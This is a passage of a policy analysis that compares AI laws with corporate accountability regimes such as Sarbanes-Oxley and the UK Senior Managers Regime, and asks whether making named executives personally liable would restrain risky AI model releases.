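| EU AI Act and code | Executives and an oversight body, if the developer follows the code | Oversee risk through a committee, or leave this to another independent body | European Commission | None |
| SB 53 | Nobody in particular | Receive staff reports each quarter | California's attorney general | None |
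| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific | New York authorities | None |
| *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced | Nobody in particular, but auditors examine the company's choice | Nothing specific | Commerce Department and attorneys general | Prison for wilfully defying an emergency order |
| Delaware's duty to monitor | Directors and officers | Set up a reporting system and respond to warnings | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Damages for bad faith |
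| Sarbanes-Oxley | Chief executive and finance chief | Oversee the auditor through a committee | Securities regulator and prosecutors | Fines and prison |
| Senior Managers Regime | Each senior manager | Key directors have their own duties | Financial regulators | Fines, bans and, rarely, prison |

### Whether naming an executive restrains them

People who must sign for something have a reason to check it first. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives asked the managers below them to certify their own parts of the accounts. At an AI company, the head of testing could likewise sign for the test results and the head of security for the protection of the model weights. If either refused, the chief executive would have to resolve the problem or go ahead knowing the refusal was in writing.

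Naming an executive can also strengthen that person's control. A chief executive who could go to prison over a release might reasonably insist on making the decision, and directors might defer because the law put someone else in charge. Sarbanes-Oxley limits this effect by requiring a second executive to sign and an outside auditor to check the accounts. British regulators can reject senior managers before they are appointed. OpenAI's framework names the chief executive as the decision-maker but has no comparable outside approval or personal penalty.

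Fines would do little to restrain the richest executives. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.004% of the value of Amodei's shares in early December. Prison or a ban from running an AI company would be a greater threat, but a court would impose either only after seeing proof of what the executive knew, and by then a catastrophe might already have happened.

A law would probably work better if it made executives responsible for something others could check before a release. For example, the chief executive could certify that the board had received every written safety objection and an accurate list of completed reviews. With such a certificate, OpenAI's directors could have checked Altman's disputed account of the GPT-4 approvals against the safety board's records. A chief executive could still disclose every objection and release the model anyway.
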